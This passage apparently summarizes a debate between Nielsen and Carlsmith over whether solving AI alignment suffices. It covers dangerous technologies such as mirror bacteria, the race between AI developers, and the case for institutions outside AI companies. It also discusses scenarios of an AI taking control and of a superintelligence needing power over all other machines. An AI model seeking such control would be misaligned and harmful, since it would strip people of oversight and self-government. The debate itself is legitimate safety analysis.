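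The third step is the most uncertain, and Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. He offers some reasons for concern. Researchers accidentally engineered a form of mousepox that could kill even vaccinated mice. Other scientists have warned that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the usual ones, might escape the immune defenses of many species. The case of mirror life also shows that restraint can work, because many of the scientists pursuing it publicly gave it up.

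Nielsen adds that alignment research may increase the danger. Human feedback made chatbots more attractive as products, and the success of ChatGPT helped start a race to build more powerful systems. He says he is not recommending building misaligned machines. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is worth improving if it is weak, but a swimmer who thinks of nothing else will not reach the Olympics. He would rather see more effort go into institutions and defenses outside the AI companies.

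Carlsmith accepts much of this. Under his definition, one developer could solve alignment while somebody else's AI is about to take control, and he says that a solution in this sense is not enough by itself. But he expects safe superintelligent advisers to help with the tasks Nielsen cares about, including better governance and protection against reckless developers. Nielsen doubts that institutions could adapt in time, even with a superintelligence's help, because they usually learn from smaller failures and it might produce dangerous technologies too quickly.

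The outcome also depends on whom the machine serves. An AI that obeyed its owner would help the cultist who owned it. One that acted on the considered wishes of all humanity, as in coherent extrapolated volition, would refuse him, but it would need power over everyone else's machines to stop him from using a different AI. Nielsen thinks that competing superintelligences would likely end in disaster without far better governance, and that the alternative is for one organization to gain totalitarian dominance. Even a correct specification of an aligned superintelligence could leave people to decide whether they wanted any machine to have that much power.
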